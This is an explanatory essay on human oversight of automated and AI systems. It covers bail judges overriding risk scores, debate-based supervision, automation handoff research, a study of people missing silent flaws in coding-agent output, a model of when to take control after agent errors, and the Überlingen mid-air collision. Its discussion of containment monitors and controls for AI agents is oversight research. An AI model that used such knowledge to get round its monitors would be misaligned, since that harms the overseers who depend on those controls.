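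In some processes, such as the sealed-off contest of 2016, a needless stop does more harm than a missed one. If the harm from a missed stop (*M*) is a quarter of the harm from a needless stop (*F*), the overseer should be at least 80% sure that a stop is needed before she intervenes.

A low threshold for intervening doesn't justify acting on every vague worry. Suppose one run in a thousand goes seriously wrong, and the overseer becomes alarmed in 90% of the bad runs and 5% of the good ones. When she is alarmed, the chance that something is seriously wrong is only about 1.8%, which is too low to justify a stop even if a missed failure does 20 times as much harm as a needless stop. She needs better evidence than her alarm, or a less disruptive kind of stop.

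### Bail judges who overrode a risk score

These calculations depend on *p*, which is hard to measure outside a laboratory. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) came close to measuring it for judges who decide whether defendants stay in jail before trial. It covers 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. A simple algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the people it would have released and released 54% of those it would have detained.

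A fair comparison has to overcome two problems. The first is that a lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one, regardless of skill, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest scores. The second is that nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if free. The court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, and the most lenient judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the researchers could use those judges' cases to estimate roughly how such defendants behave.

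The overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than random overrides would have. These figures can't be converted directly into a value of *p*, because the comparison holds the release rate fixed, but they agree in direction with the experiments in which the AI was the stronger party.

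The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They resembled their colleagues in age, politics and experience, and they overrode the algorithm about as often and for similar-looking defendants. The difference seems to lie in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money problems, while the weaker ones put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to dramatic events. After a hearing in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more low-risk people, with no detectable benefit.

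The other field studies that Angelova and colleagues review are mostly discouraging too. Managers who often overrode a hiring test ended up with worse employees, and most departures from a guideline on treating irregular heartbeats had no measurable justification. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more.

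A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, was more favourable to human judgement. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared a judge's bail decisions made with and without a risk assessment. The decisions differed from the tool's recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge hadn't seen it and in about 24% when the judge had. Seeing it did not make the decisions more accurate. But the tool alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have caused no trouble if released without it.

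The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In cases the judge decided without seeing the Dane County tool's advice, the tool recommended cash bail about 36% of the time and the judge imposed it 25% of the time. Some of the tool's errors may therefore come from a strict cut-off rather than a poor ranking of defendants. Angelova and colleagues removed the effect of the cut-off by holding the release rate fixed. So a person may be worse than a system at telling cases apart and still be right that the system is too strict overall. An overseer who notices that a containment monitor is too strict would do better to propose a new setting for future runs than to release agents one at a time.

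Judges may also override or follow recommendations for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that the recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision, presumably because the judge can share the blame if a released defendant commits a crime. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. They went back to normal soon after, and misconduct hardly changed throughout.

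Such effects may be small in most cases. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, concludes that these tools have had at most modest effects so far and that researchers still know little about how judges respond to them. But the incentive matters when an overseer decides whether to stop a process. If she will lose her job over a missed disaster but hear nothing about a needless stop, she will put *F* close to zero and stop far too often. If her employer complains about every delay, she will set *F* too high and stop too rarely.

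### Information and values that the measure leaves out

Defenders of human discretion can reply that the studies score people on the wrong thing. A judge may know something about a defendant that no database contains, or may care about something besides misconduct, so a decision that looks wrong in the data might be a good one.

Angelova and colleagues chose bail partly because the law allows these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, which weakens the objection that judges who overrule an algorithm may be pursuing other aims. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent crimes, and when they looked separately at defendants of different races and ages. But if a judge released a mother to keep her children out of care and she missed her court date, the method would still count the release as an error. The method would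 be much harder to justify in sentencing, where judges may legally pursue several aims at once.

If an overseer really has better information, her overrides should produce better results even on the official measure, as they did for the best tenth of the judges, so her claim to know better can be tested. This test doesn't work when she overrides the system because of a value that the measure ignores. When the traveller rejects Bali because she hates long flights, counting correct verdicts can't show that she is right, and she doesn't need it to, since it is her holiday. For this kind of override, *p* has to mean the chance that the system's answer is wrong by the standard that the overseer is entitled to apply.

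An overseer can defend any override by appealing to a value that nobody wrote down, which leaves room for abuse. Stating such values before the process starts limits this, although some considerations will come up only once the process produces an answer.

Vaccaro and colleagues raise a related objection to their own 2024 result. Most of the experiments measured average accuracy, but in radiology or bail decisions a few rare errors can cause most of the harm. A person who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if she catches those errors. This is the same reasoning behind the stopping threshold when *M* is large.

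### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

An experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022) seemed to show that people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. People who discussed difficult questions with a language model did better than either people or the model alone. Participants reported cross-examining the model, which looked like an early form of oversight.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the transcripts and suggest a simpler explanation, that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the others. On questions of factual knowledge, people who ended up with the right answer had exchanged fewer messages with the model than people who got it wrong (4.5 on average, against 5.6). Accuracy was highest when they had not consulted it at all. The explanation is plausible but unproven, because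 people also talk longer about harder questions, which would produce the same pattern. The pattern was absent in a second task about long stories that participants had no time to read, where they could have known little already.

This strategy is close to the one that Peng and colleagues' theorem permits, and it works as long as the human knows things that the system doesn't. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions for certain. A model gets 70% of those right and 60% of the others, so it scores 64% alone and 76% with her. A later model gets 99% of the questions she knows right and 90% of the others, so it scores 93.6% alone and 94% with her. She knows as much as before, but her contribution has shrunk from 12 percentage points to less than half a point. All of the pair's remaining mistakes are on questions where she defers to the model.

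The combined score of a person and a model is a poor measure of whether she can supervise the model, because it keeps rising as the model improves, even as her ability to detect its errors disappears. A better test is whether the pair beats a person who always accepts the model's answer, particularly on questions she couldn't have answered herself.

Recchia and colleagues ran such a test with 192 people and questions chosen to be too hard for them. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people who could question it freely were right 69% of the time. Those who first read the model's arguments for both possible answers were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone. In an earlier version of the paper, also titled *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), reading both arguments improved accuracy when the model was wrong. An opposing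 argument may therefore help people recognize when an override is justified, even if it doesn't raise their average accuracy.

More research by the overseer may not help. In the main experiment, 106 people saw the model's answers to questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, then looked for evidence online. Half also received a list of questions to investigate, written by the same model. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, including the wrong ones. An overseer who researches a justified doubt may therefore dismiss it and let the process continue.

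## What people miss when automation hands control back

The people in those studies judged a recommendation that was already complete. An overseer who takes over partway through a task she has only been watching has to work out where it stands before she can do anything useful. Researchers have studied such takeovers for decades, mostly with pilots, drivers and air traffic controllers. Many of their experiments test a takeover in the middle of a task, but from a single automated system, usually because it has failed, so the results apply to AI-versus-AI processes only by analogy. They show how much people miss when they only watch, which an overseer should allow for before she decides that she could do better than the systems.

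### An expert system that failed

A 1995 experiment is the classic demonstration of the out-of-the-loop problem. People made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that applies specialist knowledge to recommend a decision. The experiment compared five ways of sharing the work:

- The person decided without help.
- The system recommended an option and the person decided.
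- The system acted if the person consented.
- The system acted unless the person vetoed its choice.
- The system decided and acted alone.

The expert system then failed, and people had to decide for themselves. The more of the work the system had been doing, the longer they tended to take and the less situation awareness they tended to have. The degree of automation had a rank correlation of about −0.84 with both performance after the failure and situation awareness. A correlation of −1 would mean that every step towards automation made people worse. This one is weaker because some of the five arrangements did not differ significantly.

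The consent arrangement matches Baum and Laux's gate, and the veto arrangement matches their switch. Both give the person some part in each decision. In the experiment, such intermediate arrangements did better than full automation at keeping people aware and ready to take over.

The harm was delay, which matters far more when an agent is making payments than when a judge is following a debate.

### Better results until the automation fails

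A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments, including the one on navigation, that compared at least two degrees of automation. It divided tasks into stages, from gathering information to carrying out an action, and counted automation as a higher degree if it did more of the work at a given stage or covered later stages.

| Measure | Experiments | Average rank correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
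| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload reported by the participants | 12 | −0.24 |

In an analysis of 18 experiments, more automation improved routine performance but made people worse at taking over when it broke down. The analysis used only the order of the conditions in each experiment, so it shows the direction of these effects but not their size. With more automation, situation awareness fell in five experiments, was unaffected in four and rose in two. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments.

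The damage seemed greatest where automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a failure. Judging by the individual results, only two of the six measured performance after a failure, so the −0.90 is much weaker evidence than it looks. The pattern is still plausible, because people remember a situation better when they have had to choose what to do about it.

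If a containment monitor lists suspicious actions and leaves the overseer to decide whether to freeze the agent, she has a reason to follow the agent's work. A monitor that freezes agents by itself reacts much faster, but she will know less about the agent when the monitor fails.

Choosing a middle level of automation doesn't reliably avoid this trade-off. Willems and Heiney (2002), in *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment*, tested 16 certified controllers in simulations with no, limited or full automated support. The controllers' situation awareness was lowest with limited support on some measures and with full support on others. Where expert observers saw a difference in performance, controllers did better with more automation. Lower awareness may therefore go unnoticed for as long as the automation works.

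The kind of help also matters. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) used a finer scale of automation in a task where conditions kept changing. Endsley summarises results for a ten-level scale in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*. In normal conditions, people did better when the computer carried out actions for them and worse when it helped them think of options. After a failure, they recovered most slowly if they had been able to queue tasks in advance. A person who gives an AI agent ten jobs in the morning and comes back at lunchtime is in much the same position.

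### Why watching leaves people unprepared

Endsley lists several causes, and each needs a different remedy. One is lapsed vigilance. People find it hard to keep watching a system that almost never goes wrong, and the more they trust it, the less they check. Rotating overseers or giving them shorter shifts may help.

A second cause is passive processing. A person who makes decisions has to combine facts and predict what will follow, while someone who only watches can see the same facts without combining them. The 1995 experiment suggested that this was the most likely reason for the loss of awareness. An overseer of a debate might stay more active by writing down, after each round, which claim she expects the opponent to attack. Nobody appears to have tested this, and activity alone may not be enough, since the judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment who could question the debaters were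 no more accurate than those who only read.

Automation also changes the feedback people get. A pilot flying by hand feels the aircraft respond, but one who has programmed a route has to check a display to see what it is doing. Better displays can restore some of the missing information, but they can't make anyone think about it. The last cause, lost skill, develops over months or years, so short experiments usually don't detect it.

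Endsley's account of the crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, shows that people can take over from automation without understanding the whole situation. The experienced crew wanted to fly to a navigation beacon called Rozo, marked R on their chart. They entered R into the flight computer, where it stood for a different beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned left, away from Cali. The crew noticed more than a minute later and spent several minutes trying to understand what had happened. They then turned back towards the right course, but the aircraft had been descending the whole time. They knew their altitude but gave no sign of knowing how close the ground was until an alarm sounded.

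The crew had corrected the fault they noticed but missed the more dangerous one. An overseer could make the same mistake if she takes over from an agent because it is using the wrong file. She may switch to the right file without checking what the agent has already done with the wrong one.

### Hands on the wheel and control of the car

Driving researchers distinguish the moment a person starts to act from the moment they are in control. Cars with partial automation steer and manage their speed while the driver watches the road. With conditional automation, the driver may look away but must take over when the car issues a request. *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (Soares, Lobo and colleagues, 2021) reviews 36 simulator studies of takeovers. All of them report a takeover time, which runs from the car's request to the driver's first input on the steering wheel or pedals.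 If there is no request, it starts when the danger becomes visible.

Designers of conditionally automated cars allow several seconds for this transition. A driver who grabs the wheel after one second has a short takeover time, even if she needs several more seconds to see which lane is free. At 108 km/h, the car travels 30 metres every second. Far fewer studies report measures that come closer to adequate control. Nine report how close in time the car came to a collision, and eight report how many drivers crashed. Takeover times therefore give a minimum for how long people need, and there is far less evidence on when they are driving well again.

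A longer takeover time isn't always worse. Drivers took longer when the first warning gave them more time, presumably because they could look around before acting. Soares and colleagues discuss an earlier review, which found that drivers reacted faster in urgent situations, when they weren't holding a device, when the warning used sound or vibration, and when they had already done one takeover in the experiment. Practice may also help overseers of AI systems.

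Researchers use simulators because they can't ethically put people in danger on real roads. Simulators let them present the same hazard to every driver and compare one warning or distraction with another. They are less reliable for predicting how long drivers will need to take over in real traffic. Soares and colleagues found shorter takeover times and fewer crashes in experiments that used basic simulators and gave drivers no second task. A drill in which an overseer expects an alarm and has nothing else to do could similarly overstate how well the overseer would respond in real operation.

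The problem also occurs outside simulators. *Transport safety and human factors in the era of automation* (Papadimitriou, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which a test vehicle followed another car until a conflict arose. In the experiment, 28% of participants crashed, mainly because they trusted the automation too much. Papadimitriou and colleagues conclude that operators must regain awareness of the system before they can take control effectively, and that they may not have time.

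For an overseer of AI agents, the equivalent of a first touch is pressing the pause button, and adequate control means understanding what the agent has done and what it was about to do. If she knows she has lost track, she can still stop the process, provided that halting the agent is safe, because stopping requires only the button. But she should delay taking over until she has caught up.

### Giving the automation the first minutes

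Nuclear plants have a design rule for this kind of delay. Automatic safety systems must be able to handle an accident for a set period without help from the operators, who may still be trying to understand what has gone wrong. The rule doesn't prevent operators from acting sooner.

A similar rule for AI agents would specify how long containment must hold without human help. Suppose an overseer needs 15 minutes to read an agent's logs and understand why a monitor raised an alarm. If the monitor only sends her a message, the agent can keep acting during that time. Blocking the agent's access to accounts and files would give her time to think, and the rule would require the block to last at least 15 minutes.

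The rule works only if designers can foresee the accident and give the automatic system a safe response to it. Blocking an agent's access is often safe, but not if the agent is halfway through moving a hospital's records and has deleted the old copies. There is also less experience with adaptive automation, which changes how much it does while running. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, notes in a research report that designers have few guidelines for deciding which tasks adaptive automation should handle or how its key features should work.

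### Code that looked right

In most takeover experiments, people know when they have to act, because the automation breaks down or an alarm sounds. AI agents often fail without such a signal. To study how well people notice these failures, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In two others, its code contained a flaw but passed the automatic checks. In the remaining two, the flaw made the checks fail, and a comment explained the problem.

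Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The code had to pass the checks before they handed it over, but Dissanayake and colleagues told them that passing didn't guarantee it was right. The agent had finished its first version by then, so the study tests whether people realise that they need to step in before the work goes any further, not whether they would interrupt an agent at work.

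Participants readily spotted the visible failures but fixed only 28 of the 71 silent flaws. Of the 43 cases in which the flaw remained, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five in 34. Nearly all of them had done some checking:

| How far the checking got | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
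| Produced evidence that exposed the flaw | 35 |
| Recognised the flaw | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two flaws in other ways, one of them by reading the code directly.

The largest drop was between participants who checked something and those who checked the right thing. In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not reveal this. A participant who entered one charge and an equal refund would see at once that the balance wasn't zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence like this but, in Endsley's terms, perceived the result without understanding it.

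Programming skill helped more than experience with AI. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent flaws, intermediate programmers 39% and beginners 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the flaw and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, but fixing a flaw also takes time, so this doesn't prove that slower review works better.

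Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent flaws they fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the second round. This fits Berger and colleagues' argument that people need feedback to work well with AI. But every participant got the feedback, so practice could also explain the improvement. Participants' confidence did not become a better predictor of whether the code was right.

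A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent flaws that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. However, those 11 cases came from six people, and participants did no better overall on silent flaws that came after a visible failure than on those before one. Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds up, an overseer shouldn't assume that an alarm last week has made her more careful today.

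### Whether overseeing erodes the skills it needs

These participants came for a single session, but Mitchell and colleagues are concerned with what happens over months and years. They argue that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called the irony of automation. As a system takes on more of the work, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is going on, and so is least prepared when finally needed.

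Mitchell and colleagues see the same thing starting to happen with AI agents. Experienced developers who supervise coding agents take shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a reliable description of what it will do, or assuming code is correct because it passes its tests. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study also took the second shortcut. People who use agents for work they have never done themselves may never develop the skills to check it.

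Reasonable evidence supports the claim that people who hand work to automation practise less and check less. The claim that this makes them worse overseers over time is harder to establish. A study would have to follow the same people for months, test them regularly on planted errors, and compare them with a group that kept doing the work by hand. Much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns people who use AI to write essays or find answers, not people whose job is to supervise it. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants even improved within a session, so people who get regular feedback on planted errors may gain skill from overseeing.

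Mitchell and colleagues propose measures that would be worth taking even if the decline is small. Developers can add pauses at important points and design displays that help people recover their awareness after a break. Organisations can rotate overseers, train them to recognise fatigue and have them keep doing some of the work themselves. Keeping overseers involved in the work has the biggest drawback, because it gives up part of the time the agents were meant to save.

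### Where human involvement improved the results

Other research is more favourable to human intervention. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of three systems, Cocoa, CowPilot and Magentic-UI, in which people working with an agent got better results than the agent did alone. It also cites an experiment in which collaboration improved performance with both real and simulated users. These studies come closer to testing intervention during a process than most handoff research does, because people can redirect the agent or take over while it works. However, they involve one agent and its user, not two systems that check each other.

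These results seem to conflict with Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that people and AI together usually do worse than the better of the two alone. What people contribute may explain part of the difference. With Magentic-UI, a user who wants museum tickets can edit the agent's plan to buy from the museum's own website, take over the browser if the agent gets stuck, and approve the payment. Like the traveller who hates long flights, she knows something the agent doesn't. Users also changed their minds about what counted as a good result while the agent was working. When success depends on what the user wants, her involvement can improve the outcome even if she is poor at finding the agent's mistakes.

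Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' experiments suggest that people are poor at catching an agent's errors. Twelve employees of a large technology company, all familiar with such agents, used Magentic-UI for three tasks at once and could intervene whenever they liked. Of the 31 attempts that ran to completion, 16 still ended with a wrong result. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts were wrong. The experiments did not include a comparison with the agent working alone, so people may have prevented other errors.

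They then tried to make the errors easier to see with a new display that set out what the task required and what the agent had assumed. In a test, 12 participants found errors faster with it (Hedges' g = −0.65 for time), but their accuracy barely changed (g = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (g = 0.85). Twelve people are too few to settle the size of any of these effects, but a display that makes overseers faster and more confident without making them more accurate could lead them to approve bad work sooner.

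In all three studies, people had to judge work that looked reasonable. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often justified their decision by saying the agent had followed a sensible process. Displays that emphasised the overall process made this worse because they hid mistakes in carrying it out. An orderly exchange about a false quotation could mislead the overseer of a debate in the same way.

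### Taking over after a run of errors

If people need time to recover their awareness, an overseer can't take over after every small mistake. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical model of when she should step in, based on the idea that an agent's errors come in clusters. In one recorded session, a coding agent tried to read a file from the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right one. It later reported that a necessary piece of setup was missing when it was there. Such a false belief stays in the agent's working record and can lead to further errors.

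Yan and colleagues represent this with a *Hawkes process*, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. In its simplest form, the rate of errors at time *t* is

λ(*t*) = μ + Σ α*e*^(−β(*t* − *tᵢ*)),

where μ is the normal rate, the sum runs over past errors at times *tᵢ*, α is the increase caused by each error, and β sets how quickly the increase fades. Their full model has two types of error, false beliefs and faulty actions, and each type can make the other more likely.

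Yan and colleagues tested whether past errors help to predict new ones, using records of 163 sessions of coding agents at work and 950 runs in which agents faced goals that conflicted with their constraints. In both sets, a model that took past errors into account predicted new data better than a similar model that didn't. The test of the coding sessions used only 52 errors, and the researchers call the analyses exploratory.

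Better prediction also doesn't show that one error causes the next. An agent may make several errors in a row because the task has become difficult. If a false belief is causing the errors, a person who takes over can correct it and stop the errors. But if the cause is a hard task, she will face the same difficulty with less knowledge of the work so far.

The model compares the errors a person could prevent with the costs of her time, of checking and of each handoff. As a simpler example, suppose an agent normally makes one mistake every ten hours, a rate of 0.1 per hour. Each mistake raises the rate by 0.5 mistakes per hour, and this increase halves every hour. A mistake costs $200, and human control costs $50 an hour more than leaving the agent to work. Suppose at first that the overseer prevents every mistake from the moment she takes over.

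Just after a single mistake, the rate is 0.6 per hour, so the agent's expected losses are $120 an hour. If a second mistake follows an hour later, the rate just after it is 0.1 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.85 per hour, and the expected losses are $170 an hour. In both cases the overseer should keep control until the rate falls to 0.25, when the expected losses equal the cost of her time. The first two rows of the table show the total savings up to that point.

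| Situation | Saving from a takeover, before handoff costs |
|---|---|
| One recent mistake | $49 |
| Two mistakes an hour apart | $103 |
| Two mistakes, but the overseer prevents nothing in her first hour | −$25 |
| Two mistakes, but the overseer learns of them two hours late | $1 |

If handing control over and back costs $80 in total, taking over is worth the cost after two mistakes but not after one. The example doesn't count the further mistakes that new mistakes would trigger, and including them would strengthen the case for taking over. In the last two rows, the advantage of taking over disappears even if handoffs are free, because the danger is greatest just after the mistakes, when the overseer is either still catching up or unaware of them.

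Yan and colleagues tested their full model in a simulation. A policy that learned when to hand over control scored better than leaving either the AI or the human in charge throughout. When the AI started in control and past errors had half their standard effect on new ones, the policy gave the human control only 0.9% of the time. This share rose to 46.4% at the standard effect and 73.6% at one and a half times the standard effect. When handoffs carried a larger penalty, the policy switched less often and stayed longer with whoever had started. The simulation can't establish whether real overseers would benefit, but it shows what an overseer should do if its assumptions hold.

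In the model, using the human carries a penalty, but she is reliable. She can still face errors while in control, but checking always reduces the chance that one error leads to another, and she doesn't lose her grasp of the project by watching the agent. Each handoff carries a fixed penalty. In the handoff experiments, by contrast, people made slow or poor decisions for a period after taking over, and this effect tended to be larger when the automation had been doing more. The first takeover after a long quiet period is therefore the most disruptive, so the overseer has a reason to keep control a little longer once she has caught up.

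Yan and colleagues also exclude emergencies. Their overseer chooses how quickly a handoff is likely to happen, not the exact moment, and they note that a critical incident may require an immediate override. An overseer should immediately stop an agent that has begun deleting a company's records, regardless of the agent's recent history or the drawbacks of a handoff.

The model's other main assumption is that the overseer learns of errors promptly, so a period without recorded errors is a reason to give control back to the agent. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that slow detection would let errors accumulate and might make sustained supervision more valuable. Silent errors can make the record badly misleading. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study left 43 of 71 silent flaws in place while actively reviewing the code, so an hour without recorded errors may mean that the agent has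 recovered or that nobody has found its latest mistake.

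## The Überlingen collision of 2002

A person can take over a whole task, but can also change one part of a process while the rest continues as before. On 1 July 2002, an air traffic controller told one of two converging aircraft to descend, and seconds later a collision-avoidance computer gave the other the same instruction. The aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, and all 71 people on board died.

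People intervened here while two automated systems were coordinating, so the accident is closer to an AI-versus-AI process than most handoff experiments are. But the two systems were cooperating and followed fixed rules, so the case is evidence, by analogy, about changing one half of a coordinated process, not about intervening between competing AI systems.

### How two aircraft coordinate

Airliners carry TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. It exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and recalculates every second how long until each reaches its closest point. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives the thresholds for high altitudes. At 48 seconds before the closest point, pilots hear "traffic, traffic" and should look for the other aircraft without changing course. At 35 seconds, they get a *resolution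 advisory*, an instruction to climb or descend.

If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". According to BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German report on the accident, the units avoid making the aircraft cross each other's height. Near Überlingen both aircraft were flying at about 36,000 feet, but the Boeing was some 50 feet lower, so its crew was told to descend.

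The pilots then have to fly the manoeuvre themselves. TCAS assumes that they react within five seconds and climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. In the remaining 30 seconds, each aircraft moves about 750 feet, ignoring the time to build up speed. If both crews comply, the aircraft pass about 1,500 feet apart. If one stays level, the gap is still about 750 feet. But if one does the opposite of its advisory, both move the same way and the gap is close to zero, which is much worse than if it had stayed level.

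### The last minute

The Tupolev, a Bashkirian Airlines charter flight from Moscow to Barcelona, carried 69 people. The Boeing was a DHL cargo flight from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots on board. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both, because Germany had delegated that airspace to Switzerland. The aircraft were approaching each other at right angles and getting about 365 metres closer every second.

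| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews hear "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS advises the Boeing to descend faster |
| 19 | The controller gives the Tupolev the wrong position for the Boeing |
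| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its "TCAS descent", but the controller doesn't hear it |
| 8 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's pilots had already started to descend when TCAS advised them to climb. The copilot, who had no assigned duties on this flight, pointed out that TCAS said "climb". The captain answered that the controller was guiding them down, and the copilot asked, "Descend?"

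Nobody had yet acknowledged the controller's instruction, so he repeated it more firmly. The BFU thinks the crew hadn't replied because they were disagreeing. The controller couldn't know that he was interrupting the only person questioning his order. His repetition ended the discussion, and the pilots took it as confirmation that descending was right.

The captain died in the collision, so his reasons are uncertain. BFU suggests that he trusted controllers, doubted that he could follow TCAS against a controller's instruction, or did not know that the other aircraft would normally receive the complementary advisory. Neither pilot had practised TCAS manoeuvres in a simulator, and the airline said that neither had ever received a real advisory. BFU assumes that they would have climbed if the controller had not spoken first.

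The Tupolev's crew had seen the Boeing's lights, but on a dark night nobody could judge its height or path until the last few seconds. The controller also told them the traffic was ahead to the right when it was ahead to the left, and the captain seems to have searched the wrong part of the sky.

### What the controller could see

The controller's radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds, and in that time the aircraft came more than four kilometres closer together. The Boeing's descent became clear on his screen only eight seconds before the collision. TCAS did not send its advisories to the ground, so he could learn of them only by radio. The Boeing's crew reported their advisory 23 seconds after receiving it, as soon as the frequency was free, but another aircraft was calling the controller at the same time on a different frequency.

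By then the controller was no longer watching. He had seen the Tupolev start to descend, thought the problem was solved and turned to a delayed Airbus approaching Friedrichshafen. In Endsley's terms, he had perceived the conflict but wrongly projected how it would develop. The BFU doubts that he could have found a safe instruction in time even if he had noticed that the Tupolev and the Boeing were both descending.

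His first mistake was to notice the conflict too late. To keep the aircraft the required distance apart, he needed to tell the Tupolev to descend at least a minute earlier. But that night he was working without much of his usual support:

- He was alone. His colleague had gone to rest in a lounge, a practice that managers had tolerated for years.
- He was using two workstations with different radio frequencies and radar screens set to different scales.
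- Maintenance had disabled the visual conflict warning, which would have alerted him about two and a half minutes before the collision. Nobody had told him it was off.
- Technicians had switched off the main telephone lines, and a fault in the backup system kept him from reaching Friedrichshafen, which took up more of his attention.

Controllers in Karlsruhe, Germany, saw a warning on their system more than two minutes before the collision. They tried eleven times to phone Zurich but couldn't get through. They could have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but the rules required them to coordinate with the responsible controller first. The BFU defends their decision to hold back, on the grounds that a third voice would have caused confusion and the crews may not have been listening to that frequency. An audible alarm went off in Zurich 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody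 in the room heard it.

BFU names the late instruction and the Tupolev's descent against its advisory as the immediate causes, and the contradictory rules and inadequate night staffing as systemic ones. Johnson's *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (2004), written for the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, puts more weight on how managers prepared for the maintenance. It describes the result as an "error inducing" environment and criticises BFU for giving little guidance on assessing such risks beforehand. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, accepted that it had not run its controller training and safety management properly.

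### Two plans that would each have worked

The controller wanted the Tupolev to descend while the Boeing stayed level. The BFU concludes that this would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by impact, so it would have passed well below a Boeing still at 36,000 feet. Eurocontrol simulations show that the first TCAS advisories would also have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately.

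| | Boeing stays level | Boeing descends |
|---|---|---|
| Tupolev climbs | Neither plan, but still a gap | The TCAS plan |
| Tupolev descends | The controller's plan | What happened |

The aircraft collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller's plan while the Boeing's crew followed the TCAS plan. The controller gave his first instruction seven seconds before the TCAS advisories, so it did not interfere with the TCAS plan at the time. It began to interfere when the Tupolev's crew kept following it after TCAS had advised them to climb. The Boeing's crew did not know this and kept following their own advisory to descend.

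The Boeing's crew then followed the procedure correctly, which made the situation worse. The Tupolev had started down first and was slightly lower, so when the Boeing descended faster, as TCAS advised, the gap between them shrank. When someone changes one part of a running process, the rest of the process may therefore counteract the change, even if the people or systems running it are doing everything right.

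The controller's instruction would have been safe a minute earlier, because TCAS would never have needed to issue an advisory. The accident shows that an overseer who sees only part of a coordinated process may not be able to tell when a sensible instruction has become dangerous. It does not follow that everything should be left to automation.

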